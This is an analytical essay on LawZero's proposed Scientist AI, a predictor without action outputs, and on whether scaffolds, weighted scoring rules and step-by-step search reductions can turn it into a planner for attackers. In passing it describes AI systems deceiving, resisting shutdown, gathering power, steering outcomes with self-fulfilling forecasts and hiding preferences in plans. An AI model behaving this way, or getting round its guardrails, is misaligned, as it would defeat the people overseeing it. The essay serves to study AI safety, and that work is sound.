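# Choosing actions with a scientific predictor that has no action outputs, by adding a separate plan generator

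## How a predictor without action outputs can be used to choose actions

Scientist AI is a proposed AI system that estimates how likely statements are to be true and takes no actions of its own. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose it as a safer alternative to AI agents, which plan and act in pursuit of goals. They worry mainly that people could lose control of agents. A capable agent with badly specified goals might deceive people, resist shutdown or gather power, because those things help with almost any goal. They argue that a system that only predicts would offer many of the benefits of powerful AI without that danger. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, the lead author, computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, launched a nonprofit called LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build such a system, with $40 million from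 philanthropic backers.

Someone with a few candidate plans can use the predictor to estimate the probability that each would succeed, then carry out the one most likely to succeed. A short program can do this automatically. People disagree about what protection the lack of action outputs still provides once this is possible.

### The predictor

The 2025 design has two parts. A world model generates causal theories that explain the available data. An inference machine averages over those theories to produce probabilities, giving more weight to theories that are simple and fit the data well. Later papers call the part that produces probabilities the Predictor. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) write its output as Q(y|x), the probability that statement y is true given the context x. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives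 the example of the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, with an output of 0.05.

Q is a function from pairs of statements to numbers strictly between 0 and 1. The context x can be long, and might describe a situation, list assumptions or contain a whole plan. Q is stateless, so its output depends only on the current pair. Each consistent pair has a single correct target, the Bayesian posterior probability given a fixed starting distribution over causal models and a fixed dataset. A real network would only approximate this target.

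An ordinary language model estimates the probability that a text continues with a certain word, so its probabilities reflect what people tend to write. To get probabilities about the world, the designers relabel the training data. Unless a record is a measurement, a program's output or a proof, they enter it as the fact that a certain source said something at a certain time, and the predictor estimates whether the source was right. This is important for judging plans because people write confidently about many plans that fail.

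### The three pillars of agency

Bengio and colleagues (2025) divide agency into three "pillars", each a matter of degree: affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome has none, however intelligent. A scale can only display weights (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, *The Scientist AI*, 2026), whereas a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess engine has it because it favours winning over losing. A classifier that learns only to match its probabilities to the data lacks it, but would gain a preference if its developers artificially gave one class double weight. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it.

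Bengio and colleagues claim that an AI system needs intelligence, affordances and goals to pose the dangers they describe, so removing any one of these three pillars would deal with most kinds of loss-of-control risk. They want to keep the intelligence, and they work on both of the others for redundancy. The design restricts the predictor's affordances to computing probabilities, and the training process is meant to leave it without goals.

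All of this describes the predictor alone, but someone who builds a larger system around it can put back what the design left out, as the 2025 proposal acknowledges. For example, a user could repeatedly ask the Scientist AI what an agent would do to reach some goal, have outside code execute those actions, and feed the observations back in. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues call such outside code a scaffold and note that the combined system may be agentic even if Q is not.

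### Planning as four jobs

Planning involves four steps: proposing plans, predicting what each would lead to, scoring those results against a goal, and carrying out the chosen plan. The 2025 proposal describes planning as reasoning "aimed at predicting which sequence of actions will be most successful", which makes it sound like prediction alone. A chess program that searches explicitly handles the four steps separately. One routine lists the legal moves, another works out the position after each move, an evaluation function gives each position a numerical score, and a final line of code plays the chosen move.

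The predictor, Q, only predicts. Someone has to put a plan into the context before Q can return a probability about it. That probability doesn't measure whether the result is desirable, and it has no effect until someone acts on it.

Other parts, some of them very simple, can do the remaining jobs. A proposer supplies the candidate plans. It can be a language model, a trained policy, a person, or an enumerator (a hand-written program that lists possible plans without judging them). The scaffold passes each plan to the predictor, combines the predicted probabilities into a score using weights that somebody has chosen, and acts on the result.

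Proposing and predicting are less separate than this suggests, because a good predictor could in principle reproduce a language model, as the 2026 paper argues. For each possible next word of an unfinished text, the predictor would give the probability that the text continues with that word. Together, these probabilities form the distribution from which a language model would draw. Outside code would still list the words and pick among them, but the predictor would supply the knowledge of what a sensible plan looks like. Fornasiere and colleagues would bar users of a public version from asking about the behaviour of agents, for instance what an expert would do in the user's position. A system with a separate proposer doesn't need such questions, only action-conditioned ones about what would follow if someone carried out a stated plan.

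### The scoring rule

Take a situation s, a candidate plan a, and a list of desired outcomes y₁, y₂ and so on. The scaffold computes

V(a) = Σᵢ wᵢ Q(yᵢ | s, a)

where the weight wᵢ expresses how much outcome yᵢ matters. It repeats this for every candidate and picks the plan with the highest V. If the probabilities are right, V(a) is the expected total weight of the outcomes that come true, and this holds whether or not the outcomes are independent of one another.

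Suppose a grower has three plans for a greenhouse and wants to reach a target yield while staying within a water budget. Both goals have a weight of 1.

| Plan | Probability of reaching the target yield | Probability of staying within the water budget | Score V |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 1.02 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 1.40 |

The third plan scores best. Choosing it took only six probabilities from the predictor, some addition and a comparison, without asking any model what the grower should do.

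Only the weights express the goal, so changing the goal leaves the six probabilities the same. Plan 3 scores highest as long as the weight on yield is between a quarter of the weight on water and about 6.4 times it. A grower who cares ten times as much about yield as about water gets plan 2, and one who cares five times as much about water as about yield gets plan 1. A rival who wanted the crop to fall short could set the weight on yield to −1 and the weight on water to 0, and the same code would pick plan 1, which has the lowest chance of reaching the target.

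A weighted sum values each outcome separately. A grower who values the outcomes only together can add the statement that the yield reaches the target and the water use stays within budget, because the query language in the 2026 paper allows statements joined by "and". No other plan would beat plan 3 on this statement. Given the probabilities in the table, its joint probability is at least 0.40 under plan 3, at most 0.40 under plan 2, and at most 0.35 under plan 1.

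In Q(yᵢ | s, a), a must mean that the grower carries out the plan, not just that some grower was observed doing so. Growers may water heavily because of a heatwave, which also hurts the crop, so heavy watering could go along with poor yields even where it helps. Causal modelling uses do(a) to distinguish an intervention from an observation. The 2026 paper requires the predictor to answer interventional questions about the effects of its own released predictions, and it states that the training rules do not forbid learning to answer questions about downstream consequences, including harmful ones.

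The designers could hardly remove this ability, because their own safety mechanism depends on it. They use the term "guardrail" for a check that withholds an answer or blocks an action when predicted harm is too high. For an answer, the guardrail calculates how much releasing it, rather than withholding it, would increase the predicted log-odds of a harmful event (the logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the event's probability). It withholds the answer if the increase reaches a threshold. This is close to the scoring rule, except that it considers only one outcome, harm, and applies a cut-off instead of searching for the maximum score. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a scaffold that proposes deploying a software patch. The predictor estimates the benefits, harms and uncertainty, and the deployment layer compares these estimates with preset thresholds before it allows the patch through.

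The 2025 Scientist AI proposal itself pairs a predictor with a separate generator to choose scientific experiments. There are too many possible experiments to list, so a separate network generates candidates. The Scientist AI's probabilities are used to calculate how much information each candidate is expected to yield about competing theories, and the generator is trained to propose more informative ones. Humans can then run the experiments, with a guardrail to screen out dangerous or unethical ones.

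A scaffold can also run for multiple rounds. After carrying out a step, it can write what happened into s and score the next set of plans. Bengio and colleagues describe feeding back outputs and observations like this as the way to convert the Scientist AI into an agent, and say they aim to avoid it. In terms of the pillars, the predictor provides the intelligence, the weights the goal-directedness, and whatever the scaffold controls (a water valve, a bank account) the affordances. The scaffold can also hold the memory that a stateless predictor lacks.

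### Three properties that are easy to confuse

Having no action output, refusing action-conditioned questions and having no goals can sound like one property. Each can occur without the others.

The lack of action outputs describes only the format of the predictor's output. The predictor returns a number for any question, whether it is about a plan or the weather. In the 2026 paper's formalism, Q itself returns an answer to every question.

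Refusals come from the guardrail around Q. LawZero illustrates this with a query of the form "If I do X, Y and Z", followed by a claim that the steps would produce a toxin. Q assigns the statement a probability of 55%. The guardrail then estimates a 30% chance that releasing this number would lead to a harm on the designers' list, and the scaffold returns a symbol meaning "no prediction". Because Q produces its number before the refusal, a copy of Q running without the guardrail would have the same output format but no refusals. A chatbot, by contrast, can write out plans and still refuse some requests.

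A system that never outputs actions can still have goals, depending on how it was trained. The 2025 proposal gives the example of a question-answering system that maximizes the long-term accuracy of its predictions. Such a system might improve its accuracy by giving answers that lead people to make the world more predictable. The designers' remedy is consequence-invariant training, in which no signal rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers on the world.

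Success there would not make the predictor selective about whom it helps. LawZero says that the predictor can estimate whether an action violates a moral principle but does not care about the principle. A predictor without goals has no motive to mislead any user, including one with a bad aim.

### The attacker, and three views of the missing output

The rest of the discussion concerns an attacker who has a harmful goal, an honest predictor and a separate proposer. "Honest" is used as in the 2026 paper, to mean that the predictor's probabilities are calibrated and non-strategic, though they can be wrong where data or computing power fall short. The attacker doesn't need to corrupt the predictor or give it goals, because accurate answers to action-conditioned questions are enough and the attacker supplies the weights. Whether such a person could get hold of an unguarded predictor depends on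 security and access, not on the output format.

The formal safety argument for the predictor does not cover this person. Bengio and colleagues exclude human misuse of an honest predictor from its scope, along with the safety of agentic scaffolds built on one. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) repeats both exclusions and adds that LawZero is currently researching agentic extensions. Even if the theorem is correct, it does not establish how much the missing action output hinders an attacker.

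One view is that leaving out action outputs gives no protection, because a small amount of ordinary code turns any good predictor into a planner. The designers treat the omission as part of a safeguard against accidents, in which an AI system comes to pursue goals that nobody gave it. They leave misuse to guardrails, restricted access and the law. A third view is that the protection depends on how hard good plans are to find, so the missing output matters little when a proposer that uses little compute can soon find a plan that would work, but may matter a good deal when such plans are rare.

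## The view that the missing output protects nothing

The argument for this view has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The predictor answers action-conditioned questions accurately.
2. Its answers, combined with the user's weights, rank any set of plans.
3. A few lines of code can pick the top plan and print it or carry it out.
4. Candidate plans are cheap, because a language model, a person or an enumerator can supply them.
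5. So anyone who can query the predictor can have a planner at almost no extra cost, and leaving out action outputs removes only a convenience.

The first three premises are hard to dispute. The guardrail depends on accurate answers about consequences, and choosing among the greenhouse plans took only some addition and a comparison. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues describe a scaffold that queries both the predictor and an untrusted agentic model, and such a model could serve as the proposer.

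Premise 4 is less secure. Anyone can produce plans, but for some goals very few plans would work, and even a perfect predictor can't pick a good plan from a list that contains none. People who hold this view can reply that the predictor would also help find good plans, by evaluating unfinished ones or by writing plans itself.

### Oracle AI and tool AI

The argument is older than Scientist AI. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who co-founded Skype, went through most of it by phone and email (*Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, 2011). Karnofsky expected a very capable AI system to work like Google Maps, which suggests a route but doesn't drive the car.

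Karnofsky sketched such a system as a short program. It turns the user's request into a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. It then goes through a list of all possible actions, calls a prediction function to find out what each would lead to, and reports to the user the one whose outcome has the highest utility. He thought only the prediction function would need abilities beyond those of existing people and computers.

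This is the scoring rule with an enumerator as the proposer. Tallinn objected that the arrangement was unstable, because connecting a trivial "master" program to the predictor would create a powerful optimizer. When he asked whether that would be easy, Karnofsky answered "Probably though not definitely." Karnofsky was unsure because a program that can only send data might achieve less than an able-bodied person with plenty of money.

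Tallinn and Karnofsky disagreed mainly about accidents. Tallinn feared that the prediction function might take over more hardware to work out an answer, or that developers would use it to improve its own code. Karnofsky saw nothing in the program that would make it act by itself. They largely agreed about misuse. Karnofsky defended tool AI but did not claim that it would protect anyone from a malicious user. He called the system enormously dangerous because it would help its users get whatever they wanted, and he worried more about a person using it to gain control of the world than about someone connecting it to an automatic goal.

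Karnofsky returned to the idea in 2012, in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worked on risks from AI. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the passage. He wrote that a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would maximize some parameter. The tool then summarizes the calculation for the user, while the agent executes the action. In his account, programmers can choose the tool version wherever they can separate the two steps.

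Karnofsky complained that writers on AI risk assumed an advanced AI system would be an agent. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute had argued that even a system that only answers questions needs goals, because it has to decide how to think and pick one answer out of an enormous number. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) define an oracle AI as one that acts in the world only by answering questions, and they find that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges. Karnofsky thought they were picturing an agent locked in a box. Bengio and colleagues describe the older work on oracles in much the same way, as attempts to contain a finished superintelligence. They aim instead to train a system that is very unlikely to develop preferences.

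Readers of Karnofsky's critique replied that if the two steps are separable, anyone who has a tool can replace the summary with execution. One of them added that people would have strong reasons to do so, since automatic cars, trading algorithms and autopilots are useful precisely because they act faster and better than a person could. This second point is a prediction about what ordinary developers will choose, so it makes little difference to an attacker who has already decided to build a planner and only needs to know how hard that will be.

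However, Karnofsky's tool does more than Scientist AI's predictor. The tool's first step finds the best action, so the search is over by the time the user reads the summary. The predictor supplies only the call inside the search loop. Replacing one line may turn a tool into an agent, but turning a predictor into one also takes the loop and the list of all possible actions. The loop is easy to write, but Karnofsky's program takes the list as given.

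Real route planners don't have such a list, because there are far too many routes between two distant cities. They use search methods such as A*, which repeatedly extends the most promising partial route, based partly on an estimate of the remaining distance. The Rubik's Cube shows that judging a sequence of moves can be much easier than finding a good one. A short program can work out exactly where any sequence of turns leads. But the cube has about 43 quintillion positions, and researchers didn't show that 20 moves are always enough to solve it until 2010, more than thirty years after its invention.

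### Objections to Scientist AI

Critics of the 2025 proposal made a similar case in online discussions. One objection starts from the proposal's contrast between a goal-directed chess engine and a classifier without goals. Someone could train a classifier to label chess moves by quality. It would become a chess player as soon as people played the move it rated highest, without any change to the model.

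That is true of chess, where the rules determine a complete list of moves, usually a few dozen. No such list exists for the possible designs of a greenhouse, so even a classifier that could grade any design perfectly would still need someone to draw the designs.

Another objection is that people could easily build an agent out of an oracle by accident. The oracle's answers only need to lead consistently to actions in the world, even without a feedback loop. For example, an office that always adopts the highest-scoring option has in effect built an agent. On this account, developers may find it hard to avoid creating agents.

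Defenders of the proposal accepted that scaffolding can turn a predictor into an agent, but denied that this makes the two equivalent. They argued that a system trained for years to raise a company's share price, taking many actions a second, will almost certainly become a powerful agent, because the training selects for whatever raises the price. A system scored only on its answers, and not on their effects, is under much less pressure to become an agent.

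They also pointed out that an agent adapts its outputs to the people around it, so if those people plan to resist, it does something different to get the same result. An oracle gives its best estimate of the true answer whatever the listener intends to do with it, so a listener who responds differently will bring about a different outcome.

These are good replies about the predictor, but they don't apply to a system built around it. Suppose the grower has to bid for water at an auction and asks the predictor about each possible bid. The predictions account for the rivals' likely reactions, and the code picks the bid that does best against them. If the rivals change tactics, the code picks another bid. The predictor's answers are all true, yet the combined system adapts to resistance just as an agent would. The defenders conceded that a scaffold with a feedback loop could in principle produce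 dangerous agency. The critics agreed that the design probably pushes away from agency but mainly doubted that this would hold at superhuman ability.

Another criticism is that systems that act will outcompete systems that don't, because they can run experiments and decide what to look at next. Bengio and colleagues reply that a scaffold can do the searching and data-gathering under explicit rules, while nobody trains the predictor on the results it brings about. If the critics are right, the predictor will be weaker than its rivals, and therefore also less useful to an attacker.

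### Building a plan one step at a time

A system that only gives yes-or-no answers can still convey a plan. A computer can store any plan as a string of ones and zeros, so a user could ask for the plan one bit at a time. But "Is the first bit 1?" has no clear answer if several plans would work. A better question comes from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need.

Computer scientists distinguish between deciding whether a problem has a solution and finding one. For many problems, a fast way to decide also gives a fast way to find. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Suppose we have a device that always decides this correctly, and a formula that has a solution. We set the first variable to true and use the device to check whether the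 remaining formula still has a solution. If it does, we keep that value, and otherwise we switch it to false. We then repeat this for each remaining variable. With n variables there are 2ⁿ combinations, but n checks are enough to find one that works. This method is called a reduction of search to decision.

The same method works for plans. Suppose the grower has to choose one of ten watering levels in each of ten weeks, which makes 10 billion possible schedules, and the predictor can determine whether a partly filled schedule has any successful completion. For the first week, the code uses the predictor to check each level in turn until it finds one that begins a successful schedule. It fixes that level and moves on to the second week. With at most ten queries a week, the whole schedule takes at most 100 queries. At a thousand queries a second, that is at most a tenth of a second, while scoring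 every schedule at the same rate would take nearly four months.

This makes the view much stronger, because premise 4 becomes almost trivial. The attacker now needs only an enumerator that lists ten options for the next step, rather than a proposer that can come up with good plans.

In practice no schedule is certain to succeed, so the code would have to check whether some completion gives, say, at least a 90% chance of reaching the target. The query language in the 2026 paper can almost express this. It includes statements about the ideal probabilities, such as that the probability of y given x is below a threshold, and the paper treats these as mathematical facts once the data are fixed. The language also has "not" and "and", which together give "or", so in principle a user could join the statements about every possible completion with "or". But queries have a maximum length, so the user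 would have to ask in ordinary words whether such a schedule exists.

### What the predictor would have to work out

A billion schedules begin with any given level in the first week. To answer the first question correctly, the predictor must determine whether at least one of them succeeds, either by searching through them somehow or by modeling greenhouses well enough to answer without a search. The step-by-step method therefore moves the search inside the predictor, and answering the 100 questions takes little computation only if the predictor can do that work efficiently.

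An ordinary action-conditioned question doesn't require the predictor to find the best continuation. If the grower asks how likely success is after starting with level 3, the predictor averages over what growers tend to do next. Suppose level 3 allows one continuation with a 95% chance of success, while all the others have about 5%, and level 6 gives 30% whatever follows. Unless growers tend to find the good continuation, the average chance of success is higher for level 6. Level 3 has the higher chance if the grower asks about the best completion, but the predictor will answer that question correctly only if it has identified the good continuation.

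Nothing guarantees that a trained predictor can do this. The ideal predictor in the 2026 paper would get every such answer right, because its probabilities already reflect everything that follows from the data, however long that takes to work out. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this can take a lot of computation, and they don't assume that the trained predictor manages it. Where computing power falls short, they want its probabilities to express the uncertainty. If such a predictor can't solve the grower's puzzle, it might give nearly the same probability for all ten levels, which wouldn't help in choosing between them.

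Computational complexity is a further reason for doubt. Nobody knows a method that solves every satisfiability problem quickly, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. If they are right, no predictor of practical size could answer all questions of this kind. But this limit concerns the hardest cases, and practical planning problems often have structure that makes them easier.

A predictor might also correctly predict that a goal is achievable without being able to identify how. A computer can quickly establish that a 600-digit number has factors other than 1 and itself without finding any of them. Similarly, a predictor could assign high probability to some schedule reaching the target because many other growers have reached it. The step-by-step method, however, needs answers about particular beginnings of a schedule. The equivalent for the 600-digit number is asking whether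 it has a factor other than 1 below a certain size. About a thousand such questions, each halving the range, would identify a factor.

But the answers don't have to be perfect. Suppose only one of the 10 billion schedules works, and that each week the predictor's answers lead the code to the right level with probability p, independently of the other weeks. A full run then succeeds with probability p¹⁰. Guessing, with p = 0.1, succeeds on average once in 10 billion runs. The rate rises to once in 1,024 runs, or about 100,000 questions in total, with p = 0.5, and to roughly once in three runs with p = 0.9. The code can check each finished schedule with an ordinary action-conditioned question and try again if it looks bad. So even mediocre judgement about unfinished plans could greatly reduce the number of runs an attacker needs.

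The independence assumption is generous, because the predictor is stateless and gives the same wrong answer each time the code repeats a question. To get a different result, the code would have to deliberately try lower-ranked options. If the predictor ranks the right path low at every step, following its rankings could be worse than guessing.

The Scientist AI design also includes the Explainer, a trained model that might help with such questions by suggesting intermediate statements relevant to a query. The predictor estimates how likely these statements are to be true, and the system averages over several sets of them to reach a better answer. Bengio and colleagues compare this to sketching a proof, which can justify more confidence in a conjecture than a quick guess would. If the question is whether any schedule reaches the target, an especially useful statement would describe a schedule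 that does. The system can also return these statements as an explanation of its answer, so a user who asked only whether a plan exists might receive a plan.

That would make the Explainer a proposer that comes with the predictor. The designers include it to save computation and improve predictions. How well it would find plans is an open question.

### Using the predictor as its own proposer

A more direct way to get plans from the predictor is to have it reproduce a language model, with outside code picking each next word according to the predictor's probabilities. According to Claim 4.9 of the 2026 paper, this is possible in principle for any predictor that comes close enough to its training target.

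For each possible next token (a word or part of a word), the paper forms the statement that the finished text continues with that token. Each statement is in effect a very long "or" over every way the text could go on after the token.

The number of questions would not be much of an obstacle. The code could number the tokens in binary and ask for one binary digit of the next token's number at a time, given the digits already drawn. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that takes 16 questions per token, or 3,200 for a plan 200 tokens long. Asking about every token in the vocabulary separately would take 10 million questions for the same plan.

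The claim assumes that relabelling the training data adds information about who said what without removing any. It also assumes that the predictor is accurate on these rather artificial statements, and that developers can reach that accuracy with about the same data, computing power and network designs as a language model. Bengio and colleagues call the claim an engineering requirement and say they have not verified empirically that current training procedures meet it. The assumption about accuracy seems the most doubtful. A predictor could be excellent on questions about rainfall or chemistry and still produce clumsy text, since small errors in the probabilities can build up over hundreds of tokens.

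The designers have a reason to want the claim to be true, because it supports their case that the predictor keeps all of a language model's abilities. But if they are right, the predictor could act as its own plan generator unless its operators block questions of this kind, which the designers intend to have done in a public version.

It is less clear what an attacker would gain, because the recovered generator would write the sort of plan that people write, and anyone can already get that from an ordinary language model. Asking the predictor how a plan continues, given that somebody carried it out and it succeeded, would be more useful. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a plan given success is proportional to the probability that somebody would write it, multiplied by the probability that it would then succeed. A predictor that answered such questions well would both propose and judge plans,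 though it would still rarely produce one that hardly anyone would think of writing. To choose even the first word well, it would have to identify which continuations lead to success, which is the same search that the predictor has to do internally in the step-by-step method.

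## The designers' view: a safeguard against accidents, with misuse left to access rules

LawZero's researchers hope to train the predictor so that it has no aims of its own and its answers serve no hidden purpose. They don't claim that its output format would stop anyone from building a planner around it.

### Why a probability leaves little room for hidden aims

In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues trace the danger to "implicit agency", meaning goal-directed behaviour that nobody specified. They describe two sources. First, a model that learns to imitate human writing may pick up human drives, including self-preservation, along with the facts. Second, developers usually train the model further on what users or graders like. LawZero argues that this amounts to training it to choose outputs for their effects, which leads to flattery and unintended goals.

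A request for a plan gives such a model much more freedom than a request for a probability. If a grower asks an assistant for a watering schedule, hundreds of schedules might be about equally good. An assistant with a hidden preference for a certain brand of pump could choose a schedule that needs that pump, and the grower would see nothing wrong. If the grower instead asks how likely a particular schedule is to reach the target yield, there is only one right answer given the data and the starting assumptions. A predictor could favour the pump only by giving a wrong number, which training penalizes. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the predictor has no freedom in choosing its output because it can only give its best estimate.

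For the designers, then, leaving out action outputs mainly removes the choice among equally good answers.

Some questions bring that choice back. If a question rests on a contradiction, the laws of probability allow any answer, so the 2025 design would reject such questions. Self-fulfilling predictions are harder to handle. Suppose people would rush to buy a shop's hose fittings if the predictor said they would probably run out, but would stay home if it said they would probably last. Either forecast could be accurate, so the predictor could choose between two futures without making an error. In the 2026 design, the scaffold makes this choice by an explicit rule that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast with the lower predicted harm. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing the forecast that commits least about the future.

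### Consequence-invariant training

Under consequence-invariant training, developers may not favour or penalize a predictor for the effects of its answers, whether those effects are real, predicted or desired. The rule in the 2026 paper covers the training objective, the updates to the network and the choice among its saved versions.

Suppose developers have two versions of a greenhouse predictor that fit the data equally well, but growers who used version A had better harvests. Choosing version A for that reason would break the rule, even though the developers mean well. Version A might have achieved this by exaggerating the risk of drought, and repeated selection of this kind would favour predictors that steer growers' decisions.

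The developers may still add the harvest records to the data for a later training run, as evidence about how greenhouses work. That training doesn't reward the later predictor for having caused a good harvest. The rule also lets the predictor learn what would follow from an action. Fornasiere and colleagues compare this to the laws of physics, which describe how an apple will fall regardless of who is sitting underneath.

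Bengio and colleagues also define consequence-invariant training mathematically. They consider ways of relabelling possible futures that leave the past and all the starting probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails in every future coin toss. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a predictor and its relabelled counterpart alike. A process that rewarded one outcome over an equally likely alternative would fail this test, because swapping the outcomes would swap the rewards.

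The designers illustrate the idea with a number that moves up or down by one at each step. The predictor forecasts the chance of an upward move, and any forecast between 25% and 75% makes itself true. A predictor could therefore steer the number towards 10 without ever being inaccurate, which would require pushing it up at both 5 and −5. A consequence-invariant predictor can't do this, because if it pushes the number up at 5, it must push it down equally hard at −5. It could still steer the number towards 0, since that treats both sides alike. The protection therefore depends on which symmetries a situation has.

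Bengio and colleagues call this a strong requirement that is hard to check from a system's behaviour, and they may eventually relax it. They argue that an objective that rewards outcomes would violate the mathematical definition, but leave the exact relationship between the definition and the plain-language rule to future work.

### The safety bound

Following the rule doesn't guarantee that a predictor will have no goals, because one could arise by accident. The designers worry more about this happening partway through training than at the beginning or end. A randomly initialized network is very unlikely to have a coherent goal, since pursuing one takes many coordinated choices, and the ideal posterior that training is meant to approximate has no goal.

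To address this, Bengio and colleagues prove a bound that applies at every step of training. They begin with a harmful event H, such as an AI system escaping human oversight, and a limit on acceptable risk, A_safe. A predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than A_safe, compared with a system that never answers. They then group predictors into bands by training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the ideal ones. The bound is

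probability that training yields a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the networks are random.
- C_bad is a cap on how many times larger training can make that share within a band.

If at most one predictor in a billion were dangerous in every band, and training could multiply that share by at most 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. If training could multiply the share by a billion, the bound would be 1, which is true of any probability.

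The chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is the sum, over all the bands, of the chance of landing in a band times the dangerous share of that band. Each share is at most C_bad × R_shell, and the chances of landing in the bands add up to 1, so the total is also at most C_bad × R_shell. The difficult part is showing that C_bad and R_shell are small.

Bengio and colleagues expect R_shell to be small because, to cause the harms they have in mind, a predictor would have to underestimate risk repeatedly and in a consistent pattern, while staying accurate enough elsewhere to remain in its band. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 critical turns for each of 100 users. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

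They present that number only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the number depends heavily on that assumption, and a network's errors often have a common cause. A predictor that generally underestimated gradual influence might make most of the 10,000 errors together, so the relevant chance would be closer to the chance of that one flaw. They acknowledge a version of this problem in the appendix, where they note that dangerous predictors could be much less rare if the harmful errors hardly affect the training loss.

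The argument that C_bad is small relies on consequence-invariant training. No training signal rewards harmful outcomes, so training could favour dangerous predictors only if they happened to share a feature that training does respond to, such as internal coherence. A test proposed in the appendix is to check whether the information available to the training algorithm can predict which networks in a band belong to a stand-in for the dangerous group.

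The theorem itself formally needs only a finite C_bad and a training process that never reaches kinds of predictor that random initialization could not produce. The wider safety argument also relies on several assumptions:

- Dangerous predictors are rare in every band before training.
- Training is consequence-invariant, and any choices that the scaffold makes follow explicit, audited criteria.
- The starting assumptions and the data are neutral, so nobody has engineered them to steer the result.
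- Training gives enough weight to questions about harm.
- Even with the ideal predictor, the guardrail keeps the total added risk below A_safe.

Nobody can directly compute either factor. Almost no random network predicts well, so researchers can't generate networks at random and count the dangerous ones in the accurate bands. They could search a band for dangerous predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it. For now, the theorem shows what the designers would have to establish but doesn't give a probability.

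The argument also depends on the predictor being trained from scratch. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues planned to first fine-tune an existing frontier model into a guardrail, and to train a full Scientist AI later. Be Giant reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. If these products start from an existing language model, the claim that training begins without goals won't directly apply to them.

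### Honest answers in the hands of an outsider

Suppose training succeeds completely, so that the predictor gives exactly the ideal probabilities, has no aims, and its outputs are not deceptive. The scoring rule then works better than it would with an imperfect predictor, because the only errors in its scores come from limited data. The theorem concerns predictors that underestimate harm, but an attacker who selects plans by their predicted success wants accurate predictions. The designers expect more computing power to make the predictor both safer and more accurate, and the added accuracy would also help this attacker.

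The definition of a dangerous predictor counts any rise in the chance of H that results from the guarded system's answers, including a rise caused by their misuse. If honest answers helped attackers enough to exceed A_safe, the ideal predictor would count as dangerous, and so, probably, would most predictors close to it. R_shell would then be near 1 and the bound would be useless. The designers avoid this by assuming that the guardrail is adequate for the ideal predictor. The argument therefore assumes protection against misuse through the official interface. It does not apply to a copy running without the guardrail, because the definition covers only guarded deployment.

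Bengio and colleagues, who designed Scientist AI, wrote in 2025 that preventing misuse takes further measures. They described how users could turn the system into an agent or exploit its knowledge directly, for example to tailor propaganda. They proposed technical guardrails, security around the system, and laws and treaties, and stressed that technical solutions alone would not be enough.

A predictor without goals removes one route to a dangerous agent, but they also acknowledged that misuse could still lead to the accident they want to prevent. Somebody might deliberately turn the predictor into an unguarded agent for military or economic purposes and then lose control of it. Later in the same paper, they said people may eventually need a safe superintelligent agent for defence, partly because hostile actors might convert a non-agentic system in this way.

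Besides misuse and agentic scaffolds, the 2026 paper also excludes adversarial queries, deployments in which several predictors interact, and harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes. It measures risk by the ideal posterior's estimates, so the predictor could miss a hazard that the data don't reveal, and the theorem might not cover it either.

### A free generator and a neutral estimator

LawZero's own design pairs the predictor with a separate source of ideas. Fornasiere and colleagues call the predictor the estimator and the source of ideas the generator. The generator writes hypotheses, arguments and explanations, much like the Explainer in the later paper. The estimator predicts how likely each statement is to be true.

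Only the estimator has to be neutral. The generator may produce misleading or even self-serving arguments, because the estimator checks them before they have any effect. Fornasiere and colleagues compare this to proof systems in computer science, where a weaker but reliable "verifier" checks proofs from a powerful but untrusted "prover". A bad proof does no harm if the verifier rejects it, so an untrusted prover can still be useful.

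An attacker's system would have the same structure as LawZero's guardrail. A language model could serve as the generator and write plans instead of explanations, since the estimator can evaluate the claim that a plan would succeed like any other statement. The main difference is that the guardrail would let an action through if the predicted harm is low enough, while the attacker's code would accept the plan most likely to achieve the attacker's goal. The 2026 paper requires scaffolds to choose by explicit, audited criteria, but an attacker's criteria would be explicit without anyone else being able to audit them.

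This structure helps an attacker for the same reason it helps LawZero. Someone who relies on a language model alone risks getting a plan that is persuasive but doesn't work, or one in which the model has included something that serves its own goals. A neutral estimator reduces both risks for whoever runs the system.

Because the predictor is neutral, it won't lower the score of a good plan or raise the score of a bad one to advance a goal of its own, even when people misuse the system. If the system does something terrible, the cause will be the weights, the list of plans, an unintentional error or the code that acts on the result. People can read the weights and the code more easily than a goal hidden inside a neural network.

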